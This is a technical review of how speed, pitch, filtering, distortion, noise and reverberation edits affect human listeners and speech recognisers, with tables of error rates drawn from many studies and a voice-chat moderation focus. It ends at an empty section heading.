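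Training a recogniser on people who naturally talk fast may not prepare it for sped-up recordings. When one speaker read as fast as she could while remaining intelligible, her stretches of speech became 1.7 times shorter and her silences seven times shorter. Earlier research cited by Valentini-Botinhao and colleagues found that fast talkers also shorten vowels more than consonants. An ordinary speed edit shortens everything equally, so the consonants may be shorter than in natural speech of the same overall speed. Listeners understood sped-up recordings of her normal reading better than her natural fast speech, probably because fast talkers slur or drop sounds.

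If a direct speech classifier pads every clip to 30 seconds and averages over the whole input, speeding up the whole clip reduces a slur's contribution to the average. The slur still occupies the same share of the clip, but a smaller share of the padded input. At 1.5 times normal speed, a half-second slur fills about 17 vectors instead of 25. This reduction is in addition to any effect of the unfamiliar sound.

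### How fast listeners can follow

How hard a sped-up recording is to follow depends on the talker's original pace as well as the speed factor. Some people talk twice as fast as others, so speeds are easier to compare in syllables per second. In Gransier, Peeters and Wouters (2023), *The importance of temporal-fine structure to perceive time-compressed speech*, 14 young adults with normal hearing listened to time-compressed Dutch sentences and repeated them aloud. The original recordings were slow and very clear, at 2.5 syllables a second. The listeners understood 99.8% of the keywords at 6.6 syllables a second and 41.9% at 15.6.

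Valentini-Botinhao and colleagues started from a more usual reading speed of 4.65 syllables a second. Twenty native English speakers typed what they heard, and missed fewer than 5% of the words at double speed and 20.5% at triple speed. In a second experiment, listeners missed 20.3% at triple speed. The researchers counted only missing words and ignored word order, so this measure is more lenient than the word error rate (WER) used for recognisers.

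Ghitza played telephone numbers to eight listeners and asked them for the last four digits of each. They did well even at four times normal speed, but they had only eleven words to choose from. The table puts the three studies on the same scale.

| Study | Original speed (syllables per second) | Edited speed (syllables per second) | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gransier and colleagues, sentences | 2.5 | 6.6 | 99.8% of keywords |
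| Gransier and colleagues, sentences | 2.5 | 15.6 | 41.9% of keywords |
| Valentini-Botinhao and colleagues, sentences | 4.65 | 9.3 | over 95% of words |
| Valentini-Botinhao and colleagues, sentences | 4.65 | 14.0 | 79.5% of words |
| Ghitza, digits | about 3 | about 6 | 99% |
| Ghitza, digits | about 3 | about 9 | 96% |
| Ghitza, digits | about 3 | about 12 | 91% |

Listeners understand nearly everything up to about nine syllables a second, and comprehension declines at faster rates. Ghitza argues that nine is a limit set by a brain rhythm that follows the syllables and cannot go much faster. This explanation is disputable, since listeners still understood most of the words in the English sentences at 14 syllables a second, but the three studies agree reasonably well on where comprehension begins to fall.

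Individual listeners can differ greatly from the average. At 15.6 syllables a second, the weakest listener in the Dutch study understood 12.5% of the keywords and the strongest 84.4%. The ability to follow speeded speech also declines with age, according to earlier work cited by Gransier and colleagues.

Noise further lowers the speed at which people can understand speech. *Model-Guided Design of Low-Context Speech Probes for Cochlear Synaptopathy* (2026) tested people with and without self-reported hearing difficulties on speech with 40% time compression. Averaged over quiet and noisy conditions, compression reduced accuracy by 9.3 percentage points in people who reported difficulties and 4.5 points in those who did not. The two groups did about equally well on uncompressed speech in noise, and differed significantly only when the speech was both compressed and noisy. Laboratory results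 for young people with headphones probably overstate how well players in a noisy game can follow sped-up speech.

The length of pauses also affects intelligibility. At triple speed, listeners to the English sentences missed 15.3% of the words when the software left the pauses at their original length, compared with 20.3% when it shortened everything equally. The words were equally fast in both versions. Two clips with the same overall speed factor can therefore differ in intelligibility, and a tester who reports only the change in total duration misses this difference.

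### How recognisers respond to faster speech

The most recent measurements come from *PAREDA* (Jin, Srirag and Joshi, 2026), a 3.9-hour dataset in which three people discuss research papers on language technology. Their accents are Australian, Indian and northern Chinese. The researchers tested three speech recognisers on the recordings at normal speed and at 1.5 times normal speed: OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper, Microsoft's Phi-4, and CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper that also transcribes hesitations.

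| Recogniser | Australian speaker, WER (%) | Indian speaker, WER (%) | Chinese speaker, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 18.2 → 26.0 | 9.6 → 14.8 | 15.0 → 20.8 |
| Phi-4 | 8.6 → 20.8 | 9.0 → 16.2 | 8.6 → 23.0 |
| CrisperWhisper | 5.1 → 25.6 | 4.1 → 17.1 | 4.4 → 22.2 |

Every recogniser's WER rose for every speaker, by between 5 and 20 percentage points. CrisperWhisper was easily the most accurate at normal speed, but its accuracy fell the most. Its WER on the Australian speaker rose fivefold, almost to Whisper's level. Jin and colleagues describe it as the most accurate of the three on edited speech, but their figures show that Phi-4 was more accurate for two of the three speakers at the higher speed.

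Part of CrisperWhisper's large loss may come from how the researchers made the reference transcripts, which was to correct CrisperWhisper's output at normal speed by hand. Any error or spelling choice they left in place would count in CrisperWhisper's favour and against the other two, making its error rate at normal speed look lower than it was. This can't explain the whole increase, because even the smallest rise, Whisper's on the Indian speaker, was about 50%.

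The study has other limits. It had only one speaker per accent, so it cannot separate the effect of an accent from that of a particular voice. The paper describes the edit only as making the speech 1.5 times faster, so the pitch may have risen as well. Conversations full of research terms are also harder to transcribe than most voice chat. The dataset still illustrates one risk for moderation. At normal speed, Whisper's smallest version got 35 of 117 occurrences of specialist terms wrong, but only 62 of 966 for common grammatical words. If a slur is rare in a recogniser's training data, its error rate may be closer to that of specialist terms.

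Speech Robust Bench tests resampling and time-stretching separately, each at four faster speeds, up to double, and four slower speeds, down to half. Whisper handled such edits better than Canary. Shah and colleagues suggest the reason is that Whisper's training data included music, film soundtracks and other processed audio. Training data can't be the only factor, because OpenAI trained both Whisper's small "base" version and large-v2 on 680,000 hours of audio, yet base had about eight times the adjusted added error on special effects. This group includes changes of speed and pitch as well as effects such as chorus and boosted bass.

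Whisper also lost the fewest percentage points in the discussions of research papers, so it tolerated speed changes comparatively well in both studies. Speed changes still caused a rise of 5 to 8 points for Whisper on spontaneous speech.

Speeding up a recording makes some parts of it harder to recognise than others. Kawamura and Rekimoto (2023), in *AIx Speed*, trained a program to vary the speed within a sentence, going faster where a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser could still transcribe the speech accurately and slower where it could not. On audiobook recordings, the recogniser's word error rate was 12.6% at normal speed, 14.6% at a constant 1.3 times normal speed, and 13.0% when the speed varied but averaged 1.3 times normal. Most of the added errors at constant speed therefore came from a minority of difficult stretches. The program had learned from the same kind of recogniser that scored it,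 which favours the result, but 50 listeners also rated the varying version as better. For moderation, the damage depends on whether the word that makes the speech toxic falls in one of those difficult stretches.

### Why slower speech also causes errors

Slowing a recording gives the model more frames for each sound. At half speed, an 80-millisecond vowel fills sixteen frames, and no short consonant falls between frames. If too few frames were the only reason recognisers failed, slowing would help them or at least not make them worse.

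Slowing speech can increase recognition errors. Kawamura and Rekimoto found that their recogniser became less accurate below normal speed, while listeners' accuracy barely changed. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, 2022) tested several older recognisers from a quarter of normal speed to four times normal speed. Errors were lowest at normal speed and rose in both directions, more steeply for faster speech. Slowing probably causes errors because it stretches vowels beyond the lengths common in training data. It may also lengthen the silence before a "t" so much that it resembles a pause between words.

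Recognisers also make more errors on speech that is naturally slow or fast. *Voice of India* (2026), a test on Indian languages, divided recordings into four groups by speaking rate. One recogniser, Indic Conformer, had a WER of 27.6% on the slowest group, 24.8% at moderate speed and 27.5% on the fastest. *Vimarsha* (2026), another Indian benchmark, found the fewest errors at 8 to 12 characters a second. Even its best recogniser got 67.4% of words wrong on recordings with fewer than two characters a second. People who talk that slowly usually hesitate and pause a lot, so these figures are weaker evidence of the effect of stretched sounds than results from a controlled edit.

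Slower speech is not always easier for people either. In experiments with non-native listeners, *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) found that stretching a difficult word sometimes increased errors, even though listeners rated the stretched version as more intelligible. Testers who only ask people whether a slowed clip is clear may therefore get a misleading answer.

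### Speeds that people follow and recognisers do not

The most direct comparison of human listeners and a speech recogniser is still the one by Kawamura and Rekimoto. They recruited 140 English speakers in the United States and played each of them 15 audiobook sentences at randomly chosen speeds, from half to double the normal speed. A wav2vec 2.0 recogniser transcribed sentences at the same speeds. Above normal speed, the performance of listeners and recogniser declined together, with a near-perfect correlation of 0.9977. Kawamura's dissertation reports the same experiment, and the 2026 test of three recognisers at 1.5 times normal speed had no listeners.

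The high correlation shows that human and machine errors rose together as speech got faster, but not that a recogniser fails at the same speeds as a person. Suppose listeners missed 2%, 3%, 5% and 8% of the words at four increasing speeds, and a recogniser missed 12%, 18%, 30% and 48%. The correlation would be exactly 1, although the recogniser made six times as many errors at every speed. The experiment also tested only four speeds above normal, and almost any two sets of steadily rising errors correlate strongly over so few points. Kawamura and Rekimoto acknowledge that the human and machine scores differ, but show the human scores only on a graph.

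The studies suggest that at roughly 1.3 to 2 times normal speed, people still understand nearly everything but speech recognisers make noticeably more errors. The lower limit is based on one older recogniser, whose error rate rose by two percentage points at 1.3 times normal speed, and three newer ones, whose error rates rose much more at 1.5 times. The upper limit is based on 20 listeners hearing one trained voice in a quiet setting. People also seem to follow speech slowed to as little as half speed with little difficulty, while at least one recogniser gets worse, but this comes from a single experiment.

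The gap between listeners and recognisers is more certain than its limits, because none of these studies tested current recognisers and listeners on the same sped-up recordings. The limits also depend on how fast the speaker talks. Speech read at 4.65 syllables a second stays near the comfortable maximum of nine when played at double speed, whereas speech shouted at eight syllables a second would exceed that maximum if sped up by more than 12.5%.

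## Changes of pitch and frequency balance

Some edits, many of them routine, change the frequencies in a recording without changing its length. *VoxEffects* (2026), a dataset of processed speech, notes that producers typically apply a few effects to improve a recording's clarity and broadcast quality, and that these effects also shift the signal statistics that later software relies on. How much an edit disturbs recognition depends on which part of the voice's frequency pattern it changes.

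### Pitch and formants

A voiced sound begins in the throat, where the vocal folds open and close perhaps 120 times a second in a man's voice. Listeners hear this rate, the fundamental frequency, as pitch. The buzz from the folds also contains harmonics, which are fainter tones at whole multiples of the fundamental, such as 240, 360 and 480 Hz. The throat and mouth strengthen the harmonics near their resonances and weaken the rest. Phoneticians call these resonances formants and number them from the lowest up.

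For a neutral vowel, such as the "a" in "about", the vocal tract behaves roughly like a tube with one closed end, and its formants are

Fₙ = (2n − 1) · c / (4L)

where n is the number of the formant, L is the length of the tract and c is the speed of sound, about 350 metres a second in warm air. The average man's tract is 16.9 cm long, which puts the first three formants near 520, 1,550 and 2,590 Hz. The average woman's is 14.1 cm long, which puts them near 620, 1,860 and 3,100 Hz, about 20% higher.

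Moving the tongue changes the shape of the tube and produces the other vowels. According to *Pediatric Responses to Fundamental and Formant Frequency Altered Auditory Feedback*, raising the tongue lowers the first formant, and moving it forward raises the second. *Neurophysiological Correlates of Asymmetries in Vowel Perception* shows that the second formant alone can determine which vowel people hear. The study used 128 synthesised vowels with a constant pitch of 120 Hz and a first formant between 275 and 330 Hz. As the second formant rose from 476 to 2,303 Hz, English speakers heard the vowel change from "oo" to "ee". French speakers heard a third vowel in between, the one in "tu".

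### Why a shifted vowel can resemble another

A pitch shift of n semitones multiplies every frequency by the same factor:

new frequency = 2^(n/12) × old frequency

According to *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026), the usual way to shift pitch is to time-stretch the recording and then resample it to its original duration. Resampling moves the formants along with the pitch. Some programs can correct the formants afterwards, so a tester needs to say whether the software did so.

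The table gives typical formants for two English vowels and shows the effect of using software to raise the word "look", spoken by a man, by three semitones (a quarter of an octave).

| Vowel | First formant (Hz) | Second formant (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| "look", man | 440 | 1,020 |
| "luck", man | 640 | 1,190 |
| "look", man, raised by three semitones | 523 | 1,213 |
| "look", woman | 470 | 1,160 |

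The raised vowel is closer to the man's "luck" than to his original "look", but it is closer still to a woman's "look", and a listener who takes the voice for a woman's will hear the right word. Listeners can judge the speaker's size from the pitch, the higher formants and the other vowels in the sentence. The shift also preserves the ratio of the second formant to the first, which is 2.3 in both versions of the man's "look" and 1.9 in his "luck".

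A recogniser can make the same adjustment if its training included enough different voices, since its encoder receives the surrounding speech too. A shift of three semitones multiplies frequencies by 1.19, almost exactly the average ratio between the lengths of men's and women's vocal tracts, so at least the formants stay in a familiar range. Raising a man's voice by an octave halves the apparent length of his vocal tract to about 8.5 cm, roughly an infant's, but the speech keeps an adult's rhythm and vocabulary. Training data is unlikely to contain anyone who sounds like that. According to *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026), recognisers have difficulty even with real children's speech, partly because of its high pitch.

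Lowering the pitch by an octave also reduces the highest frequency in a recording sampled at 16 kHz from 8,000 to 4,000 Hz, leaving the top half of the frequency range empty. The hiss that distinguishes "s" from "sh" moves down to where a recogniser would normally detect the upper formants of a vowel.

### Pitch shifts and direct classifiers

The effect of a pitch shift on a direct classifier depends on how far the shift moves its encoder's vectors. *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (2026) compared several encoders on shifts of up to eight semitones in either direction. Whisper's encoder reacted least to shifts of one or two semitones, while VGGish, an older encoder for general sounds, reacted strongly to them. A toxicity classifier built on Whisper's encoder, such as VoiceSHIELD, may tolerate small shifts better than one built on VGGish. However,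 the study concerned audio in general, and the distance a vector moves is not enough to predict whether the toxicity score will rise or fall.

Small pitch shifts can change a classifier's label. In *SoundVote* (2026), a model that identifies everyday sounds changed its label for 28.5% of clips after a downward shift of two semitones and for 32.0% after three. The clips were not speech, and some of the changes may have corrected mistakes.

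The music study is a closer parallel to a missed violation because pitch shifting lowered the scores of a detector of AI-generated music. The detector still ranked generated music above human music very reliably. If a toxicity classifier behaved the same way, it would miss toxic clips at its old threshold, but a lower threshold would recover many of them because they would still tend to score higher than harmless clips.

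### Filters and bass boost

A filter strengthens or weakens each frequency by a fixed amount. If X is the spectrum of the original sound, Y the spectrum of the edited one and H the filter's effect at each frequency, then

log |Y(f)|² = log |X(f)|² + log |H(f)|²

On a logarithmic spectrogram, the filter adds the same number to every point in a row. Mild filtering therefore changes the brightness of the rows but leaves the pattern along each row intact. Information disappears only where the filter pushes a row below the background noise or the smallest value the software stores.

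A low-pass filter removes high frequencies and makes speech sound muffled. A cutoff at 4,000 Hz keeps the first three formants but removes much of the energy of "s" and "f". A cutoff at 500 Hz removes the second formant of nearly every vowel, so "oo" and "ee" become almost identical. A high-pass filter removes low frequencies and makes a voice sound thin, as if from a small loudspeaker. It can remove the fundamental frequency without changing the pitch people hear, because listeners can infer pitch from the spacing of the remaining harmonics.

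Bass boost amplifies low frequencies, which Wang and colleagues define in their moderation tests as typically 20 to 200 Hz. That range contains the fundamental frequency of many voices but none of the formants that distinguish vowels, and it covers only about five to eight of the 80 bands in a typical spectrogram. The boost can still damage higher frequencies indirectly. Whisper's preprocessing flattens everything more than 80 dB below the loudest point in a clip. If an extreme boost makes the bass 50 dB louder than anything else, only 30 dB of that 80 dB range remains for the other frequencies, and weak consonants may disappear. The boosted signal may also exceed the largest value the file format can store, which cuts off its peaks.

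### Tremolo, ring modulation and distortion

Tremolo makes the volume rise and fall regularly. It multiplies the sound by a slow wave that stays positive. For a tone of frequency f, a tremolo rate of g and a depth of m, the result is

(1 + m·cos 2πgt) · cos 2πft = cos 2πft + (m/2)·cos 2π(f − g)t + (m/2)·cos 2π(f + g)t

The original tone remains, with a weaker tone on each side. Speech Robust Bench, the recogniser benchmark described earlier, uses a rate of 20 Hz, which adds tones at 480 and 520 Hz to a 500 Hz tone. The added tones are too close to the original to affect the formants much, and the changes in volume over time matter more. One cycle lasts 50 milliseconds, or five columns of the spectrogram. At full depth, the volume is below half its peak for 25 milliseconds of each cycle, and the burst of a "t" can fall almost entirely within that time.

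Ring modulation also multiplies two waves, but without the constant 1 that preserves the original. Multiplying a 500 Hz tone by a 100 Hz tone gives

cos(2π·500t) · cos(2π·100t) = ½·cos(2π·400t) + ½·cos(2π·600t)

Ring modulation with a 100 Hz tone replaces a 500 Hz tone with tones at 400 Hz and 600 Hz. It splits every harmonic of a voice in the same way, so harmonics at 120, 240 and 360 Hz become tones at 20, 140, 220, 260, 340 and 460 Hz, which are no longer multiples of the voice's pitch. The result sounds metallic because bells also have unevenly spaced tones. Each formant also splits into two copies 200 Hz apart, which drastically changes a first formant near 300 Hz but only slightly blurs a third formant near 2,500 Hz. Recognisers should therefore have most trouble distinguishing vowels that differ in their first formant, though Speech Robust Bench does not include ring modulation, so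 its results cannot confirm this.

Distortion usually means clipping, which flattens the parts of a wave that exceed some limit. A clipped 500 Hz tone gains tones at 1,500 Hz, 2,500 Hz and other odd multiples. When several tones are present, clipping also creates tones at the sums and differences of their frequencies. In a steady voice, these all fall on multiples of the fundamental, so the pitch stays the same. But the added energy fills the valleys between formants, which makes vowels harder to tell apart.

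The names of these edits are not standard, so results for two edits with the same name may not be comparable. The tremolo in Wang and colleagues' tests varies pitch as well as volume, to imitate a frightened voice. In *VocalGrad*, a 2026 test of audio-language models, "distortion" means lowering the sampling rate, which works more like a low-pass filter.

### Recogniser results for pitch, filtering and effects

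Shah and colleagues shifted pitch up and down by a quarter of an octave to a full octave. They grouped pitch shifts with speed changes, bass boost, tremolo and other special effects. A separate category, audio processing, contains high-pass and low-pass filters, resampling to lower rates, and amplification by 10 to 40 times, which in practice clips the signal. The table shows results for audiobook recordings. The last two columns give added word errors, adjusted for sound quality and averaged over all edits and severities in the category. Lower values are better.

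| Recogniser | WER on clean speech (%) | Special effects (adjusted) | Audio processing (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Canary 1B | 1.7 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| Whisper base | 5.9 | 14.8 | 63.6 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 3.0 | 15.8 | 24.7 |

Canary made fewer than half as many errors as Whisper large-v2 on clean audiobooks, but its adjusted added error on special effects was eight times as high. Canary's added error was also higher than Whisper's on TED talks (10.6 versus 2.3), Spanish speech (16.0 versus 4.0), and French speech (13.0 versus 5.6). Canary's weakness on changes of speed and pitch contributes to this gap.

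Canary had no comparable weakness in audio processing outside the audiobooks. It scored 15.3 on TED talks against Whisper's 12.5, and did slightly better than Whisper on French speech, at 15.2 against 15.5. This fits Shah and colleagues' suggestion that Whisper had learned from music and film soundtracks, where altered voices are common. If Whisper were more robust in general, its advantage would have appeared in both categories.

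The adjusted scores give pitch shifts little weight because the benchmark divides added errors by an estimate of lost quality. That estimate is 58.0 for the mildest upward pitch shift and 18.3 for the mildest bass boost, so the same number of added errors counts about a third as much after the pitch shift. These averages also hide differences in severity, because they combine a shifted voice that could pass for another adult's with one that no adult could produce.

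### Tests on newer recognisers

Tay and colleagues tested seven current recognisers on the WildASR benchmark, which includes clipping and two kinds of telephone audio. To simulate clipping, they flattened the top 40% of amplitude values in each recording and then restored its overall loudness. For telephone audio, they reduced the sampling rate to 8 kHz, which removes everything above 4,000 Hz, and applied either the G.711 or the GSM telephone codec. The table shows error rates averaged over the seven recognisers, with conversation first and read speech second. These are word error rates for English and character error rates for the other languages.

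| Language | Unedited (%) | Clipping (%) | G.711 (%) | GSM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.9 / 4.1 | 30.6 / 15.6 | 20.5 / 10.4 | 22.9 / 5.2 |
| Chinese | 14.6 / 7.8 | 37.3 / 17.9 | 16.9 / 8.6 | 25.0 / 9.4 |
| Japanese | 19.7 / 5.1 | 52.0 / 13.6 | 29.1 / 6.7 | 33.8 / 10.5 |
| Korean | 19.5 / 5.9 | 46.6 / 18.5 | 24.8 / 8.8 | 47.6 / 7.9 |

Clipping nearly quadrupled the error rate on read English and raised it by 32 points on Japanese conversation. It increased errors more than either kind of telephone audio in every case except Korean conversation over GSM. Recognisers that do well on clean speech in 2026 can evidently still fail on distorted speech.

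The telephone results also give a rough upper limit on how much losing high frequencies raises the error rate. Both codecs work on audio with nothing above 4,000 Hz, and each adds its own damage. If neither codec improves recognition, the missing frequencies can't account for more than the smaller of the two increases. That is 0.6 points for English conversation and 1.1 points for read English, so moderate low-pass filtering seems to be a minor problem for recognisers in English. For Japanese conversation the limit is 9.4 points, so the effect could be much larger.

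WildASR's acoustic edits do not include pitch shifting. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) tested the robustness of Canary's successor by adding music and noise, so it does not show whether the newer model still has Canary's weakness. Developers who use a newer recogniser for moderation would have to test pitch shifts themselves.

### How the edits sound

Shah and colleagues estimated sound quality with two programs. DNSMOS scores the edited clip alone, while PESQ compares it with the original. Higher scores mean worse quality.

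| Edit | DNSMOS, mildest → severest | PESQ, mildest → severest |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch up | 32.2 → 45.9 | 85.7 → 86.3 |
| Pitch down | 38.0 → 80.8 | 85.7 → 86.6 |
| Low-pass filter | 47.3 → 97.9 | 20.5 → 58.4 |
| High-pass filter | 34.3 → 81.0 | 46.2 → 74.8 |
| Bass boost | 22.5 → 56.7 | 11.6 → 54.6 |
| Tremolo | 23.1 → 111.4 | 9.9 → 75.5 |
| Amplification with clipping | 45.1 → 82.6 | 61.3 → 81.6 |

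PESQ gave seven of the eight pitch shifts almost the same bad score, about 86, probably because even a small shift moves all the harmonics away from their places in the original. The other, a downward shift of three quarters of an octave, scored 55.5, better than much smaller shifts. PESQ is therefore nearly useless for judging whether a shifted voice sounds natural. DNSMOS is closer to the situation of a listener who has never heard the speaker and so has no original for comparison. It scored the mildest upward shift at 32.2, about the same as unedited recordings of people with various accents, at 31.6. At full depth, tremolo scored worse than any other edit in the table.

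Experiments with listeners also suggest that a modest shift makes a speaker sound like a different person. *Static and dynamic formant scaling conveys body size and aggression* tested formant shifts of 1.5 to 2.5 semitones. In aggressive English speech, raising the formants by 1.5 semitones lowered listeners' ratings of the speaker's height by 11.7 points on a 100-point scale, and raising them by 2.5 semitones lowered the ratings by 19.1. The listeners were judging the speaker's body rather than listening for edits, so a suspicious moderator might still notice the shift.

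People easily hear many of these edits when their strength changes during a clip. *VocalGrad* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026) asked six people whether a property of a voice increased or decreased over a clip of about four seconds. They were right 99.3% of the time for tremolo, 90.7% for low-pass filtering and 84.7% for pitch, the lowest of the nine properties tested. A constant pitch shift should be even harder to notice, since the clip contains no unshifted speech for comparison. Ring modulation was not tested, but few listeners would mistake its metallic sound, familiar from robot voices in film and television, for an ordinary voice.

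Five audio-language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, did little better than guessing on the same questions. The best averaged 51.8%, compared with 94.4% for people. Even when pure tones replaced the speech, no model exceeded 50.4% on pitch. For volume and noise, Ryu and Yanaka found that the models' internal representations still contained the answer, but the models did not use it. A moderation system that uses such a model as its judge should not rely on it to report that a voice has been altered.

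## Added noise, echo and reverberation

Noise adds sound from another source to a recording, and an echo adds a delayed copy of the voice, whereas a filter can only strengthen or weaken sound that is already there. Both noise and echo interfere most where the speech is faint.

### How noise masks speech

When two unrelated sounds play together, their energies add. If X is the spectrum of the speech, N the spectrum of the noise and Y the spectrum of the mixture, then on average

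log |Y|² = log (|X|² + |N|²)

Where the speech is much stronger than the noise, their combined energy is close to that of the speech alone. Where the speech is much weaker, the spectrogram shows almost only noise, an effect known as masking. As the noise gets louder, it therefore fills the quiet parts of the spectrogram first, such as the short silence before a "t" or the faint hiss of an "f". The strong bands of energy in the vowels stay visible at much higher noise levels.

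The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is an average over a clip, so it doesn't show this difference. The table compares, at three ratios, a sound at the average level of the speech with a consonant 20 dB weaker, a plausible figure for a soft "f".

| SNR of the clip | Power of speech relative to noise | Size of the speech wave relative to noise | Noise as a share of the energy, average sound | Noise as a share of the energy, weak consonant |
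|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 100 times | 10 times | 1% | 50% |
| 10 dB | 10 times | 3.2 times | 9% | 91% |
| 0 dB | equal | equal | 50% | 99% |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, speech is clearly louder than the noise overall, but noise makes up nine tenths of the energy during a weak consonant. The word "filth" begins and ends with such consonants, so moderate noise can leave little more than the middle of the word audible.

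Short unstressed words are also easy to mask. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* found frequent errors on pronouns even without added noise, because people tend to shorten and weaken them in spontaneous speech. These errors can hide a threat, for example when "you" at the end of a sentence is transcribed as "it".

The effect also depends on the frequencies of the noise. White noise has equal energy at every frequency, while speech has little energy at high frequencies, so white noise covers "s" and "f" sooner than a low rumble of the same power would. In *Directly comparing the listening strategies of humans and machines*, Trinh and Mandel looked for the most important parts of the spectrogram, defined as the points that tend to be audible when a listener recognises an utterance correctly in noise. Two noises at the same SNR can have very different effects if only one covers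 those points.

### Steady noise, background talk and music

Steady noise, such as a fan, covers the same frequencies all the time. Background talk rises and falls, so some of the main speaker's sounds come through in the gaps. But it also contains vowels, consonants and sometimes whole words, which a listener or recogniser can confuse with the main speaker's. Hearing researchers call this confusion informational masking, as opposed to energetic masking, in which the noise covers the speech. *Development and validation of a sentence-in-noise test for signal-to-noise ratio loss* describes four-talker babble as mainly an informational masker, even though the babble is unintelligible. A single competing talker leaves deeper gaps than four do, but a recogniser may transcribe the wrong person's words.

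Music combines these problems because sustained notes have harmonics much like those of a voice, drums cover short consonants, and sung lyrics are also speech.

Training on varied recordings, as OpenAI did with Whisper, helps speech recognisers handle realistic noise. OpenAI's tests in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) compared Whisper with 14 recognisers trained mainly on audiobooks. Many of these were more accurate than Whisper when the noise was very faint, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, but all were less accurate in pub noise at ratios below 10 dB.

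*Whisper-AT* (2023) found that Whisper's encoder, though robust to noise, retains detailed information about background sounds. A classifier could identify these sounds from Whisper's vectors, and Whisper tended to recognize speech best over the sounds that the classifier identified best. Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2025) point out in *Under the Hood* that sheep, clapping and hand saws were exceptions, since they were easy to identify but still disrupted recognition.

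People in a noisy place speak louder and change how they articulate, which is known as the Lombard effect. A voice recorded in a quiet room and mixed with noise afterwards by software lacks these adjustments, which makes it harder to recognize.

### Echo and reverberation

An echo is a delayed and usually weaker copy of a sound:

y(t) = x(t) + a · x(t − d)

Here x is the original sound, d is the delay and a is the strength of the copy. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, about the length of many speech sounds, the copy of a vowel overlaps whatever follows the vowel.

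When someone speaks in a room, the sound bounces off the walls and produces thousands of delayed copies, which merge into a continuous tail called reverberation. To simulate this, software combines the speech with a room impulse response, a record of how a room responds to a single click, so that each instant of speech gets its own fading tail. Shah and colleagues use both real and simulated rooms in their benchmark, and test simple echo separately.

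The usual measure of reverberation is RT60, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. The fading is roughly steady in decibels, so after t seconds the tail has weakened by

60 · t / RT60

Suppose a consonant begins 100 milliseconds after a vowel ends and is 20 dB weaker. With an RT60 of 0.3 seconds, the vowel's tail has faded by 20 dB when the consonant begins, so the two are about equally strong. With an RT60 of 1 second, the tail has faded by only 6 dB and is 14 dB stronger than the consonant. This example overstates the problem for a microphone near the mouth, because the direct sound reaching it is much stronger than the reflections.

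Reverberation masks speech with lingering sound from earlier speech. The lingering sound of a vowel has the same pitch and formants as the vowel, so it blurs into the next sound and fills the silence before a "t" or "k". Speaking louder does not help, because the reverberation gets louder by the same amount.

### Current recognisers in noise and reverberation

Modern recognisers tolerate moderate reverberation and even loud noise well. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on two English datasets. One dataset, Fair-Speech, contains about 26,500 recordings of people in the United States reading prompted sentences. Noise as strong as the speech (0 dB) raised the word error rate on this dataset from 4.7% to 7.4% for Qwen3-ASR 1.7B and from 7.8% to 12.1% for Whisper large-v3. Reverberation with an RT60 of 1 second raised the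 two rates only to 5.0% and 8.4%.

Qwen3-ASR passes its audio vectors to a large language model trained on text, whereas Whisper learned language patterns from transcripts of speech. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that stronger knowledge of language compensates better for noise. The figures support this only weakly, because noise increased both models' error rates by just over half, and Qwen3-ASR was already more accurate on clean speech. The two models also had different training data.

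The averages hide large differences between speakers. On the other dataset, Common Voice, noise at 10 dB raised Qwen's WER for Indian accents from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its WER for Canadian accents fell slightly. On clean Fair-Speech recordings, all nine models made the most errors on Black speakers. Qwen's WER was 8.5% for them and 2.8% for white speakers.

*Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank NatWest, found higher error rates. Ninety people with various British and other accents recorded questions about their spending, such as how much they had spent at a certain shop. The researchers altered the 2,919 usable recordings and ran them through 11 versions of current speech recognisers.

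| Condition | What the researchers added | Average WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 6.0 |
| Reverberation | Rooms with an RT60 of 0.3 to 0.8 seconds | 9.8 |
| Noise | Noise, music or babble, at 20 to −5 dB | 11.8 |
| Overlap | Competing speakers, at 20 to 5 dB | 20.0 |
| Environment | Combined device and file-format effects, with a quieter voice | 28.6 |

As informational masking would predict, competing speakers caused far more errors than the noise condition, even though the noise reached a much harsher level. The environment condition caused the most errors, but it simulates recording devices and file formats, so it is not a test of noise plus reverberation. It raised the clean error rate by 22.6 points, while the separate increases from reverberation, noise and a telephone condition total 16.5 points. Combined changes may do more damage than their separate effects suggest,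 although the study did not match the severity of the changes across conditions.

Reverberation added 3.8 points on average in the NatWest study but less than one point for Qwen and Whisper on Fair-Speech, even though the simulated room was more reverberant in the Fair-Speech test. One likely reason is that the NatWest average includes several smaller models, some designed to transcribe speech while the person is still talking.

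Noise levels are not always comparable between studies. Jin and colleagues, who tested sped-up discussions of research papers, also added what they call "−10dB" white noise. This could mean that the noise had ten times the power of the speech, or that it was 10 dB weaker than the speech, which is an SNR of +10 dB. The second reading is more plausible, because Whisper's WER rose only from 18.2% to 22.5% for the Australian speaker and from 15.0% to 21.1% for the Chinese speaker, and the louder noise would be expected to raise it more.

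Familiarity with public test sets may also inflate some recognisers' scores. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, silenced the numbers in recordings from a public test set of parliamentary speeches. Several of the best-scoring models still wrote the correct numbers, even though the rest of a sentence rarely reveals them. In some models, this kind of behaviour persisted when the researchers added noise or reverberation, but it was weaker on new recordings. A low WER on a noisy version of a well-known test set therefore does not prove that a model can transcribe noisy voice chat.

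### Where people still do better

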